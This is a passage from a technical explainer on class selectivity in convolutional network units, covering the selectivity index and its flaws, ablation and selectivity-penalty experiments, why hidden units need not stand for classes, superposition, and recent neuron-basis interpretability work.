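Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the remaining classes. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so the index lies between 0 and 1. A unit that averages 4 for huskies and 0 for every other class scores (4 − 0)/(4 + 0) = 1, while a unit that averages 4 for every class scores 0. An index of $s$ means that the top class activates the unit $(1+s)/(1-s)$ times as strongly as the other classes do on average. This ratio is about 2 at an index of 0.35, 6 at 0.7 and 19 at 0.9.

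When there are many classes, a unit can have an index close to 1 even if it responds to several of them. Suppose a unit responds equally to $k$ of $N$ classes and not at all to the others. Then $\mu_{\text{rest}} = \mu_{\max}(k-1)/(N-1)$, and the index is $(N-k)/(N+k-2)$.

| Classes that activate the unit equally | Index with 10 classes | Index with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
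| 5 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 100 | | 0.82 |

Because the class selectivity index averages a unit's responses over all the classes it doesn't prefer, a unit that responds equally to 100 dog breeds and to nothing else would score 0.82 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, the same score would mean a strong preference for one or two classes.

Chance also pushes the index above zero, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class and the preferred class is whichever of the 1,000 has the highest average activation. If a unit has no preference and its activation varies between images with a standard deviation equal to its mean, its highest class average will be roughly 50% above the others, which gives an index of about 0.2. Units that vary less would score lower, but an index of 0.2 on ImageNet is still weak evidence of any preference.

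Morcos and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information and found similar results.

### High scores from poor detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested the index in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They recorded the last three hidden layers of AlexNet for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. In the last of these layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed (about two thirds) had an index above 0.9, which by this measure is a strong preference for one class.

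They compared the index with precision, the largest share of a unit's 100 most activating images that come from a single class. Only 14 of the same 2,239 units had a precision above 0.9. The table lists the units with the highest index in each layer and one unit with high precision.

| Unit in AlexNet | Index | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer, highest index | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| First fully connected layer, highest index | 0.93 | 0.01 |
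| Second fully connected layer, highest index | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Second fully connected layer, highest precision | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Output layer, highest index | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The index and precision can disagree this much because many hidden units output zero for most images. For such a unit, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is tiny, so even a class with a modest average gets a high index. In the extreme case, a unit that responds to one photograph of a husky and to nothing else has an index of 1. The index can also be low for a unit that separates a class perfectly. If a unit outputs 0.9 for every husky and 0.8 for every other image, a threshold between the two values identifies huskies perfectly, but the index is only 0.06.

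A unit can also score almost equally for two unrelated classes, as the formula for $k$ classes suggests. Gale and colleagues found a unit with an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, though the images that activated it most strongly were most often of orangutans. In the last hidden layer, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's highest-scoring class and 0.831 for its second-highest.

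Even units that do well on both measures are poor detectors. One unit in the first fully connected layer had an index of 0.92, and 59 of its 60 most activating images were Monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch butterfly images in the data, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold includes more Monarch butterflies but also many other images. At the threshold with the best balance of hits and correct rejections, more than 99% of the images above it were not Monarch butterflies.

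That last figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because butterflies make up only 0.17% of the photographs. If a unit responded to 95% of the butterflies and only 5% of everything else, about 97% of its responses would still be false alarms. The butterfly unit contains a lot of information about butterflies, but the network could not identify them from this unit alone.

The results challenge an earlier paper by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014). *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* reported that networks trained to recognise scenes develop detectors for the objects in them. Gale and colleagues examined units that other researchers had labelled as bus detectors. The most precise one in a VGG-16 trained on scenes had an average activation of 158 for buses and 15 for other images, which gives an index of 0.82. Of the 100 images that activated it most, 53 were of buses, compared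 with only 0.3% of all the images tested. The unit plainly responds to something that buses have, and Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology.

One study generated images that activate each unit as strongly as possible and asked people whether the images for a unit had a recognisable object, animal or place in common. People answered yes 71% of the time for output units, but only about 21% for units in the last convolutional and first fully connected layers.

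### More class information per unit in later layers

Despite these problems, units' class specificity has been found to increase with depth on this index and on other measures. Morcos and colleagues found that the index rises with depth in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reports that in ResNets trained on ImageNet, the average index at the end of training was about 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two stages, 0.4 in the third and 0.7 in the last. The values were nearly the same for ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

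The values in the first two stages are only slightly above what chance could produce. Part of the rise in later stages may come from units being silent for more images, which raises the index without making a unit a better detector.

A measure of class information is more convincing if it doesn't depend on silent units. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) estimated the mutual information between a unit's activation before ReLU and the image's class. They sampled 250 units from each convolutional layer of VGG-16 and from its fully connected layers, and recorded responses to 1,500 ImageNet photographs. In the trained network, class information per unit stayed low and flat through about the first half of the network. It then rose smoothly through the last convolutional layers and abruptly in the fully connected ones. A network with random weights did not show this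 trend.

This resembles the late jump in neighbourhood overlap that Doimo and colleagues found. However, Muratore and colleagues sampled single positions in a layer's maps instead of averaging over whole channels. After the seventh of VGG-16's 13 convolutions, one position covers only 40 × 40 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide photograph, so units in the first half of the network may contain little class information simply because they cover too little of the object. The small sample could also cause errors, since 1,500 images spread over 1,000 classes would leave one or two per class. But Muratore and colleagues corrected for small samples, and the flat result for the random network suggests that the late rise is real.

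To test how easily a linear classifier could use this information, they trained one to distinguish ten ImageNet classes from the activations of 100 randomly chosen units in a layer. In the second half of the convolutional layers, its accuracy rose along with the class information in single units. In the first half, it was hardly more accurate with activations from the trained network than with those from the random one.

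Among simpler image properties, information about brightness fell sharply at the first layer of the trained network, while information about contrast peaked at the third convolution and information about edge direction peaked at the fifth. To test whether the architecture alone caused the decline in later layers, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights after it. In the hybrids, contrast information kept growing through the random convolutional layers. Training therefore causes the later layers of the normal network to discard it.

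The design follows an earlier study that recorded neurons in four successive areas of the visual cortex of anaesthetised rats while showing them ten objects in 38 views each. Neurons in the later areas carried more information about which object was present and less about brightness and contrast. VGG-16 shows the same broad trend, but four areas are too few to say which layer corresponds to which area.

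In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017) found a similar trade-off for colour. They ran the same photographs through VGG-19 and AlexNet in colour and in greyscale, and measured how much each unit's average activation changed. For colour-sensitive units, they also measured how unevenly activation was spread over classes, on a scale from 0 (the same for every class) to 1 (one class only). Average colour sensitivity fell with depth, while this class measure rose.

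Some units combined both properties. Unit 25 in VGG-19's last convolutional layer responded to yellow, and the images that activated it most were all yellow buses. Its class score was only 0.22, though this was higher than the 0.09 to 0.15 of the five other units that Engilberge and colleagues describe in detail. If buses accounted for all of the unevenness across the 20 classes, a score of 0.22 would mean that about a quarter of the unit's total activation came from buses. As with the butterfly unit, the images that activate it most make it look far more specific than it is. Engilberge and colleagues measured class scores only for colour-sensitive units, about 7% of each layer, so their results don't show how class scores change with depth in the other units.

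Selectivity also depends on what a network learns and how large it is. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025) compared a purely visual model with a closely matched one that had also learned from language. The language-trained model had more category-selective neurons, but they were less selective. A layer's average selectivity can obscure this kind of change, because the number of selective units can increase while their preference weakens, or the reverse.

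In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons with matching activation patterns in independently trained models. In vision models with 80 million to 5 billion weights, the number of these shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many shared ones. The shared neurons became more selective as the models grew, while the others remained less selective. These models were transformers, so it is uncertain whether neurons in larger convolutional networks divide in the same way.

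### A burst of selectivity in the first epoch

Ranadive and colleagues tracked the index through 90 epochs of training in ten copies of ResNet-50. Unlike accuracy, which rises gradually, the index jumped in all four stages during the first epoch. The jump came after about 2,000 batches of 128 images, or about a fifth of the training set. The index then fell within a few epochs in the first three stages and settled at the values given above, but it stayed high in the last stage.

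The class-selective units in the early layers of a trained network could be leftovers from the start of training. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network is almost linear at that stage, so the early layers learn crude features for particular classes and the later layers pass them on. As training continues, the later layers learn to combine more general features, and the early layers no longer need to favour particular classes.

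Ranadive and colleagues' main evidence is centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure that Raghu and colleagues used to compare ResNets with transformers. The first stage's representation was very similar to those of the last stage and the output layer during the first few epochs, and much less similar afterwards. This timing fits their explanation, but high similarity doesn't prove that the network is linear, because skip connections can also make two stages similar when the blocks between them are non-linear. They present the explanation as speculation and did not test it, for example by training one network that was linear at the start and another that was not.

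Smaller networks also complicate the explanation, because in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 the early jump occurred only in the last two stages. Ranadive and colleagues think this may be because these networks have fewer layers and far fewer channels.

### What happens when a selective unit is removed

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter most to a network by fixing a unit's activation at zero (ablation) and measuring how much the test loss rose. They used a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

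On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and in the later ones selectivity and damage were unrelated. In ResNet-50, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

Batch normalisation lowered the selectivity of units in the CIFAR-10 networks but raised their mutual information with the class. A lower selectivity index can therefore mean that units have become informative about several classes, rather than less useful.

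Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring how removing a unit affects accuracy on each class separately. Their main example is an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds strongly to beds. Removing that unit lowered total accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on that class by 50 points.

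Total accuracy hides this damage because it is an average. When every class has the same number of test images, the change in total accuracy is

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{c=1}^{365}\Delta_c$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the change for class $c$. A loss of 50 points in one class lowers the total by only 0.14 points. Losses of 23 and 15 points together lower it by 0.10, about half of the drop that followed the removal of the bed unit. Small gains elsewhere can cancel the rest, since removing a unit also removes some false alarms.

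For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most for a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

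Looking only at the worst-affected class can mislead, because the largest of 365 changes will look dramatic if the measurements are noisy. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's activations at random, setting one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotating everything back. This removes a mixture of units instead of a single one. Removing a real unit did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random mixture did, so the concentration of damage is not just noise.

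In these tests, selectivity predicted the loss in total accuracy poorly but the loss in the worst-affected class fairly well. It could also help predict which class would be worst affected. Zhou and colleagues fitted a predictor to the selectivity scores of units from three trained networks and applied it to two others. The predictor was right for 38% of units, far better than chance with 365 classes.

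The role of selective units also changes with depth. In a fully trained ResNet-50, Ranadive and colleagues removed more and more units from one stage at a time, starting with the most selective. In the first three stages, this reduced total accuracy less than removing units in random order, but in the last stage it reduced accuracy more. When they repeated the test during training, removing selective units from the first and third stages reduced accuracy more in the early epochs than later, though never as much as removing random units. The second stage showed no clear trend.

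In newer work too, finding a selective unit does not show that it matters. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. Restoring only those neurons did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image.

### Training networks to be less selective

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain two limits of ablation. Several units may do the same job, so removing one can seem harmless even if the job is essential. Ablation also tests only what a trained network relies on, not whether it had to learn selective units.

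They therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{SI}}$$

Here $\overline{\text{SI}}$ is the index averaged over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

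| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.35 (no penalty) | 51.6% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.12 | About the same as with no penalty |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 2.5 times | Unchanged |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | About 2% lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 5 times | 0.5% lower |
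| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10 times | About 1% lower |

These networks can therefore lose most of their selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy, and in one case accuracy improved. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. In ResNet-18, even the smallest reward did so, and a large one brought accuracy down to about 25%.

Penalizing selectivity in single units could in principle shift it to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. A stronger penalty made these sums less selective too, so most of the selectivity had not simply moved. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the selectivity of the best sums hardly changed. Class-specific directions can therefore survive close to the output even when individual units show little preference for any class.

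*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from such results that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead anyone trying to understand a network. This is a reasonable warning against treating selectivity as a requirement for good performance. Selective units can still contribute in an ordinary network, since removing the bed unit clearly harmed the recognition of bedrooms. A network trained under the penalty learns another way to recognise them, but a network that loses a unit after training has no chance to adapt.

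### Suppressing selectivity at different times

Leavitt and Morcos usually applied the penalty throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues used the same penalty to test whether the burst in the first epoch matters. They applied it to the first three stages of ResNet-50 with $\alpha = -20$, a far stronger penalty than most of those Leavitt and Morcos had found harmless.

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
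|---|---|
| From the start of training | Much lower, with no recovery over 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Close to normal |
| Only during the first four epochs | Lower at first, back to normal by epoch 20 |

The harm from suppressing selectivity at the start of training grew with the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = -1$, it made little difference whether suppression began at the start or at epoch 5. Starting immediately was worse with $\alpha = -5$, and much worse with −10 and −20. Rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs also reduced accuracy. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also did worse when the penalty began at the start, although they have no early burst in their first two stages.

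Suppressing class selectivity early in training seems to delay learning, with lasting damage only if the suppression continues. In the last row of the table, a network whose selectivity was suppressed for the whole of the usual early burst still caught up once the penalty ended. Ranadive and colleagues' conclusion that the burst is essential to successful training is therefore too strong.

It is also unclear whether the loss of selectivity itself causes the harm. With $\alpha = -20$ and an average index of 0.35, the penalty is 7, about as large as the classification loss of an untrained network with 1,000 classes ($\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$). The easiest way to reduce such a large penalty is to make each unit respond almost identically to every class, which could prevent useful features from forming. By epoch 5 those features already exist and only need adjusting. Applying an equally strong penalty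 to a property unrelated to class, at the same point in training, would show how much of the harm is specific to selectivity.

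## Why hidden units do not stand for classes as logits do

Leavitt and Morcos found that they could heavily penalise class selectivity in hidden layers with little loss of accuracy. They did not penalise it in the output layer, where selectivity is necessary because a classifier is right only when the correct class has the highest logit. This difference comes from the training loss, which assigns each logit to one class but does not specify what any hidden unit should represent.

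### What the loss fixes and what it leaves open

For an image of class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$. The label $y$ picks out one logit by its position. If someone swaps logits $i$ and $j$ for an image of class $i$, the denominator stays the same and the loss changes by $z_i - z_j$. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, for example, the loss is 0.41, and swapping the first two logits raises it to 1.41. Training therefore pushes logit $i$ up for images of class $i$ whatever the starting weights were.

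The loss doesn't fully determine the logits, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. It depends only on the differences between them. Even a logit can respond to more than one class. For example, a photograph of a husky will usually also raise the logit for Eskimo dogs.

Now take a hidden layer and the layer after it:

$$h = \operatorname{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad z = Vh + c$$

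Here $x$ is the hidden layer's input, $h$ is its activations, $W$ and $V$ are the weights of the two layers, and $b$ and $c$ are their biases. The hidden activations affect the loss only through $z$, so any change to the weights that leaves $z$ the same for every image also leaves the loss the same.

Reordering the units is one such change. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which puts the units in a different order. ReLU treats each value separately, so reordering before ReLU has the same effect as reordering afterwards, and $P^{\top}$ restores the original order:

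$$VP^{\top}\operatorname{ReLU}(PWx + Pb) = VP^{\top}P\operatorname{ReLU}(Wx + b) = Vh$$

The units in a 512-unit layer can be arranged in any of 512! orders without changing the function the network computes.

Rescaling works in the same way. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, so that it multiplies each unit by its own factor. Doubling a value before ReLU is the same as doubling it afterwards, so

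$$VD^{-1}\operatorname{ReLU}(DWx + Db) = VD^{-1}D\operatorname{ReLU}(Wx + b) = Vh$$

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes some scales cheaper than others, but it does not distinguish between orders.

The symmetry shows only that training does not assign classes to hidden positions in advance. If unit 17 responded only to cats in one network, it need not do so in a second copy trained from different starting weights. The symmetry does not rule out class-specific units, because reordering the units would move a cat detector to another position without removing it.

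A network does not need a hidden unit that stands for cats. The last layer computes weighted sums, so it can build the cat logit from many units that each respond to several classes. The loss depends only on the logits and the labels, so it is the same with or without a cat unit if the logits are the same.

### Hidden axes are not arbitrary

The choice of units as axes still matters, because rotating the layer's values before ReLU can change the output in ways the next layer's weights cannot undo. The table shows two inputs to a pair of ReLU units, with and without a 45-degree rotation.

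| Values before ReLU | After ReLU | Rotated values before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) | (1.41, 0) |

The original layer gives the two inputs different outputs, but the rotated layer gives them the same output, so no choice of weights in the next layer can tell them apart. The only invertible linear changes that later weights can always compensate for are reorderings, positive rescalings and combinations of the two.

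The next layer can undo a rotation applied after ReLU, since $VR^{\top}(Rh) = Vh$ for any rotation $R$. Linear probes and distances between images likewise do not depend on which axes a layer uses. The axes of a hidden layer are special only because ReLU cuts off negative values along them. This somewhat favors putting useful features on single units, where ReLU can set them to zero separately, but it does not favor making those features classes. That is why the axis handles in the Grand Tour corresponded to classes only at the output.

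### Four classes in two units

Classes can be perfectly readable from a network's hidden units even when no unit stands for one of them. For example, a made-up network might have two on/off units, one that is on for machines and another that is on for things with wings.

| Image | Machine unit | Wing unit | Cat logit | Eagle logit | Car logit | Aeroplane logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
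| Eagle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The logits are weighted sums of the two activations:

$$\begin{aligned} z_{\text{cat}} &= 2 - 2h_1 - 2h_2, & z_{\text{eagle}} &= -2h_1 + 2h_2,\\ z_{\text{car}} &= 2h_1 - 2h_2, & z_{\text{aeroplane}} &= -2 + 2h_1 + 2h_2 \end{aligned}$$

The correct logit is always the highest, so the accuracy is 100%. Multiplying all the weights and constants by five would also raise the softmax probability of the correct class above 99.9%.

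Each unit's average activation is 1 for its top class and 1/3 across the other three, because one of those three also turns it on. The selectivity index is therefore $(1 - 1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.5$ for both units. Either unit alone can only narrow the answer to two classes.

The same scheme works for ImageNet's 1,000 classes with only ten units, since ten on/off units have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns. Give each class its own pattern $c$, with digits $c_1$ to $c_{10}$, and let its logit be

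$$z_c = \sum_{j=1}^{10}(2c_j - 1)(2h_j - 1)$$

Each unit that matches a class's pattern adds 1 to that class's score, and each mismatch subtracts 1. The correct class scores 10, and no other class scores more than 8. Each unit is on for about half of the classes, so its class selectivity index is about 0.33.

Real networks can use far more than ten units. ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, enough to dedicate two to each class. If that layer shares units between classes, a shortage of units can't be the reason. The ten-unit code would also be fragile, because an error in one unit would usually turn one class into another. A larger layer can spread each class over many units, so that an error in any one of them has little effect.

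### How many units a real network needs for each class

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) tested how far a convolutional network uses units shared between classes. They looked for "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for cells that respond only to something very specific, such as one's grandmother's face. A grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to every cat and to nothing else.

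"Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition" tested the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using each unit's highest value anywhere on its map. The test images were objects cropped from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with boxes drawn around objects from 20 classes. Each unit was scored by average precision, which is high only if the unit ranks most images of a class above all the others. For most classes, even the best units became much less precise once the threshold was low enough to include a modest share of the class's images. Bicycles, people, cars and cats were the exceptions, each with at least one unit that came close to a grandmother cell, a unit that responds strongly to only one class.

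Agrawal and colleagues then trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 units and ranked the units by the size of their weights. They retrained each classifier on only the top few units to find out how many the class needs. They did this for the ImageNet network and for a copy they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the PASCAL classes.

| Class | Units for 50% of the full score | Units for 90% | Units for 90% after fine-tuning |
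|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 | 35 |
| Car | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 30 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 80 |

Across all 20 PASCAL classes, the median number of units needed to reach 90% of the full score was 40 before fine-tuning and 35 afterwards. The fine-tuned result is the fairer test, because PASCAL's "dog" covers more than a hundred of the ImageNet classes that the original network had learned. Training on the 20 broad classes did not give each class its own unit.

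These counts are upper bounds, because a unit's weight in the full classifier is only a rough guide to its value in a small group, and a better search might find smaller groups. The count of 1 for people may also be misleading, since people are by far the most common objects in PASCAL VOC and even a random ranking would achieve a fair share of the full score.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 most useful units for each of 20 classes and found little overlap between classes, though related classes shared more. This does not mean that each class has its own separate set of units. There are only 256 units, so each appears on about four of the 20 lists on average. Two classes must therefore share at least 15% of their lists on average, not far below the 19.5% that Agrawal and colleagues give for chance.

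Another of their experiments shows that the on/off example is less artificial than it looks. They replaced every positive activation with 1, left the zeros alone, and trained linear classifiers on the result. Mean average precision fell only from 74.1% to 73.7% for the last hidden layer, but from 65.6% to 60.8% for the last convolutional layer and from 25.1% to 17.7% for the first. Near the output, a linear classifier can therefore identify these 20 classes almost as well from which units are active as from how active they are.

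### Useful directions spread over several units

If classes are spread over units, a few well-chosen directions should do better than the same number of units. Raghu and colleagues tested this in the *SVCCA* paper by training two copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. They used SVCCA to find the directions in one layer that best matched directions in the other copy, then removed everything in the layer except the first $k$ of these directions.

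With 25 directions and no retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 units of a fully connected layer. It needed far more than 25 units to reach the same accuracy when the units were chosen at random or by highest activation.

To test whether each direction was just a single unit, Raghu and colleagues kept only the units that contributed most to the directions. Even 100 of these units gave lower accuracy than the first 20 directions. If each direction used five units or fewer, 100 units would have been enough for all 20, so the directions must use more than five units on average.

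The network's ten classes therefore do not correspond to ten units in this layer. Nor do they correspond one-to-one to the 25 directions, because SVCCA ranks directions by how well they match between networks and does not use the class labels. The experiment cannot rule out a few dedicated units, since an average of more than five units per direction still allows some directions to lie almost entirely on one unit.

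### Textures, parts and objects

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to label what hidden units do respond to in *Network Dissection*. They gathered images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit $k$, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, enlarged its map to the size of the image, and marked the area above the threshold. They compared this area, $M_k$, with the area $L_c$ that people had marked for concept $c$:

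$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The sums run over all the images. The score is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, so a "dog detector" can still miss most dogs, just as the butterfly unit in the previous section misses most butterflies.

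Colours and textures were the most common matches in early layers, and objects and parts became more common in later ones. *Curve Detectors* reports that every vision model its researchers had explored in detail contained neurons that detect curves. A curve detector responds to a specific shape, but curves occur in pictures of almost every class.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether the axes matter by randomly rotating the activations of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by about 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The network's own units are therefore much easier to interpret than random mixtures of them, as one might expect if ReLU encourages features to line up with units. The test doesn't show that units are the best axes, because it compared them only with random ones.

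A follow-up by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, applied the method to a VGG-16 trained to classify 365 kinds of scene. Many units in its last convolutional layer matched objects or parts of objects, although the training labels named only scenes. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and treetops. None of these identifies a ski resort by itself, and all four are useful for recognizing other scenes. Units that mattered to many classes tended to be easier to interpret than units that mattered to one class or none.

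### Units with several unrelated triggers

Some hidden units don't seem to represent a single thing. Researchers call these units polysemantic. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has units. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but it has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles. Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $f_i$ of length 1 and a strength $a_i$ in a given image, and that the layer's activation vector is the sum $h = \sum_i a_i f_i$. A later layer can estimate the strength of feature $i$ with a weighted sum:

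$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The last term is interference from the other features. For random directions in a layer of 512 units, each product $f_i \cdot f_j$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$. If ten other features are present at strength 1, the interference is typically about 0.14, small enough to ignore. With 200, it is about 0.63, which makes the estimate unreliable. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent from most images.

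Vision models offer some support for the assumption that features add up in this way. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) compared a vision transformer's activation vector for a photograph of a dog and a cat with its vectors for photographs of each animal alone. The vector for the joint photograph was close to a sum of the other two.

In superposition, each unit takes part in many directions and so responds to many unrelated features. But a unit can also respond to several features without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasises. For example, two units could represent exactly two features along the diagonal directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first unit would respond to both features, even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

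To find the separate features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations for each image using only a few directions from a much larger set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to that network's early layers and found that they could split some polysemantic units into features that each have a single trigger. This is direct evidence from a convolutional classifier that some units can be split, but it does not show that superposition caused the mixing.

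*Toy Models of Superposition* describes an ideal ImageNet classifier as one in which each neuron responds to a single visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Even in this ideal, there is not one unit per class.

### The case for single units in 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes much of this account, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most units can be understood on their own. The argument has extra weight because Cammarata helped introduce the original examples.

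Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer became easy to interpret. The late layers of the original architecture are still hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to ordinary faults in how deep layers learned, made worse by weak tools for viewing them.

According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article on the essay, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car unit detects V shapes, which occur in pointed animal faces, the fronts of cars, flames and jets of water, and that round shapes lower its value. Earlier researchers had generated images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, but because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs, these images tended to include fur and whiskers that had little to do with what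 the unit detects.

Cammarata also tested what happens when a layer has too few units, by cutting one early InceptionV1 layer from 480 units to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. 高 reports that each of the ten units had an interpretable but broader role, rather than the unrelated triggers that superposition would predict. One unit detected curves and rings, replacing about ten detectors for curves at different angles.

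This is good evidence against the idea that a shortage of units always makes them respond to a mix of features. But an early layer is a weak test, because curves occur in most photographs and superposition works only for features that are usually absent. Rare, specific features deeper in the network would be a stronger test. Findings on sparse autoencoders also conflict directly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that the autoencoders made some units' triggers less mixed, while Cammarata found that the autoencoders' features responded several times more broadly than the original units did.

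The essay's most quoted number is Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, which is for a language model, Qwen3-32B, not an image classifier. Neurons in this model can output positive or negative values, and each sign is a pole, so a neuron with two poles may have two jobs. Cammarata estimates that about another 7% of poles have two related jobs. He calls the audits preliminary and says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

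Other work on language models has similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single function or a clearly dominant one, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

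In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They also studied language models, opening with an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented related concepts, so the fact was spread across many neurons but could still be interpreted.

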